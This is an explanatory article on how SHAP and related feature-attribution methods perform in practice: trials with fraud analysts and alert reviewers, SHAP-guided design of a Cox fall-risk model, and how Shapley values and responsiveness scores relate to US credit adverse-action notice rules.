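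Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the trial with the same three analysts but made it more realistic by using the actual fraud rate of 15% and letting the analysts pass doubtful transactions to a senior colleague. They also measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, since accuracy ignores the size of a transaction and the different costs of the two kinds of error. They added two placebo conditions, one that listed random features as the explanation and one that listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

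| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each transaction passed to a senior colleague. The analysts were significantly slower with SHAP than with the score alone, and the revenue lost did not change significantly. They did about as well with the placebos as with the real explanations. LIME made them more confident. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% when they had only the score. With SHAP they were sure of 27%, too small a rise to rule out chance. The order of the conditions may have affected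 the times. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, and by then they may have learned to ignore the extra information.

In an older trial by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to judge the risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without them. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the trial had no condition with the predictions alone, so the whole benefit could have come from the predictions.

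### Finding faults in a model

A person who checks a model's alerts has to work out which ones are wrong. SHAP might help by showing when the model raised an alert for an implausible reason. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested this with 159 people, mostly students, in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*.

In the first experiment, a random forest used five features to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The 102 participants judged whether each of ten positive predictions was correct, first without SHAP and then with it. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. A further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. SHAP did not reduce the mental effort that participants reported either.

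The second experiment had 57 participants and a model that used 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, but large SHAP values can draw attention to features that people would otherwise overlook. For one pupil, the number of absences had a large SHAP value. Eleven of the 29 people who saw the SHAP values mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with two of the 20 who did not see them.

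Some groups in the first experiment also treated a plausible explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct. This is risky because a wrong prediction can have a plausible explanation. For example, many absences are a plausible reason to predict that a pupil will fail, but the pupil may still pass.

Finding one wrong prediction is easier than finding a fault that affects many. Covert and colleagues used SAGE to locate errors in the bank data, but they had introduced those errors themselves, so their test doesn't show that an analyst who doesn't know about a fault would find it sooner with SAGE.

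### Improving a model

Contribution scores can also help an analyst design a simpler model. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) tried this with the health records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland. They wanted to predict who would have a fall or related injury within a year, which happened to 3.85% of the people in the records.

Doctors often use Cox models, which are regressions for the time until an event, for such predictions. People can read a Cox model's weights directly, but the model captures curved effects and interactions only if the analyst adds terms for them. Yan and Tsaftaris therefore trained a random survival forest, a forest adapted to the same kind of outcome, and computed its SHAP scores. They used the scores to decide which features to leave out of the Cox model, which needed curved effects, and which pairs needed interaction terms.

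The method removed 15 of the 59 candidate features. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and interactions between age and four other features, including stroke and osteoporosis. The performance measure was concordance, which is roughly the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two people falls first. Concordance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

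| Candidate features | Model | Concordance | Number of parameters | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Original Cox model | 0.715 | 73 | 0.961 |
| 59 | With changes based on SHAP | 0.719 | 70 | 0.962 |
| 409 | Original Cox model | 0.713 | 423 | 0.846 |
| 409 | With changes based on SHAP | 0.722 | 129 | 0.952 |

With 59 features, concordance rose by 0.004 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007). The improvement is probably real but very small, at about four more correctly ranked pairs in every thousand.

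The changes made more difference when Yan and Tsaftaris started with all 409 available features. The gain in concordance was still only 0.009, but the new model had less than a third as many parameters and its predicted risks were more reliable. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

Much of this improvement may come from removing 304 features, which an analyst could also do with the lasso or stability selection. The comparison with the original Cox model therefore doesn't show that SHAP was necessary. It also doesn't show whether people design better models when they have the scores, because it compares models rather than analysts.

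### Giving reasons to the person affected

US lenders have a legal reason to explain individual decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must notify a consumer of the refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must include a statement about the Act and either the specific reasons for the refusal or notice of the right to ask for them.

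CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets out what counts as a reason:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't omit a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
- The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
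- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't simply say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit score from a credit report, a separate law requires it to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it. The lender must still give the reasons for its own decision.

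These requirements still apply in late 2026, although the rules around them have changed. In 2022 the bureau issued a circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records the circular's withdrawal on 12 May 2025, but this did not change the regulation. Amendments to the regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, they remove liability for policies that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special lending programmes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* confirms that the notice requirements remain in place.

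#### From scores to listed reasons

Under the official interpretation, a lender can choose the reasons in several ways. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and give the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons.

Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 600. An applicant scores 570.

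| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 150 | 210 | 155 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 200 | 240 | 230 |
| Income | 220 | 240 | 220 |
| Total | 570 | 690 | 605 |

The largest shortfall is 60 points for credit history when the comparison is with all applicants, but 30 points for the share of the credit limit in use when it is with those who barely passed. The main reason the lender gives could therefore depend on which accepted method it chose.

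For a points system like this one, Shapley values measured against the same group of applicants are exactly equal to the shortfalls. In a more complex model a factor has no points of its own, but it still has a Shapley value. Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed this approach at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a similar calculation:

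1. Group related features into blocks, such as everything to do with credit cards.
2. Choose reference applicants who passed.
3. Replace each reference applicant's blocks with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and record how much each replacement worsens the score.
4. Average over the orders of replacement and over the reference applicants. The block with the largest average is the leading candidate for the main reason.

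The averages add up to the gap between the refused applicant and the reference applicants even if the lender chose unsuitable reference applicants. A large value for the credit-card block doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit. The lender has to compute a block's Shapley value directly, because adding up the TreeSHAP scores for its separate features generally gives a different number.

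#### Reasons that would not change the decision

Notices are partly meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders give reasons for their decisions. They are also meant to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. A reason can help discourage discrimination without helping the applicant do either of these things.

In the example, the applicant needs 30 more points. Raising income to the average for all applicants would add only 20, so the lender would still refuse. Using only the average share of the credit limit would add 40, which is enough. A longer credit history would add the most, but it takes years to build. The shortfalls divide up the gap between this applicant and the average, but changing the decision depends on the gap to the pass mark and on what the applicant can change. The problem is worse with more complex models, where a Shapley value need not show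 how the prediction responds to a small change in the feature, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an example in which a boosted-tree model refused someone credit. None of the four features with the largest SHAP values could have changed the decision. The person could not change some of them, such as age. Others, such as the share of available credit in use, would not have led to approval at any value the person could reach. Only monthly income and having several lines of credit could have changed the decision by themselves.

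They propose scoring each feature by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval:

responsiveness = (changes to the feature that lead to approval) / (all possible changes to the feature).

In one small example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the application with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1, while age scores 0. The scores only cover changes to one feature at a time, so if every feature scores 0, the person may need to change several together or may have no way to get approval.

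Cheon and colleagues measure how the model responds, but not whether people who receive a list of responsive features later get credit. A US lender also couldn't safely send this list in place of the usual reasons, because an unchangeable feature can be a principal reason for a refusal, and the rule doesn't allow the lender to leave it out. But the lender could list the responsive features separately and explain that changing them might lead to approval.
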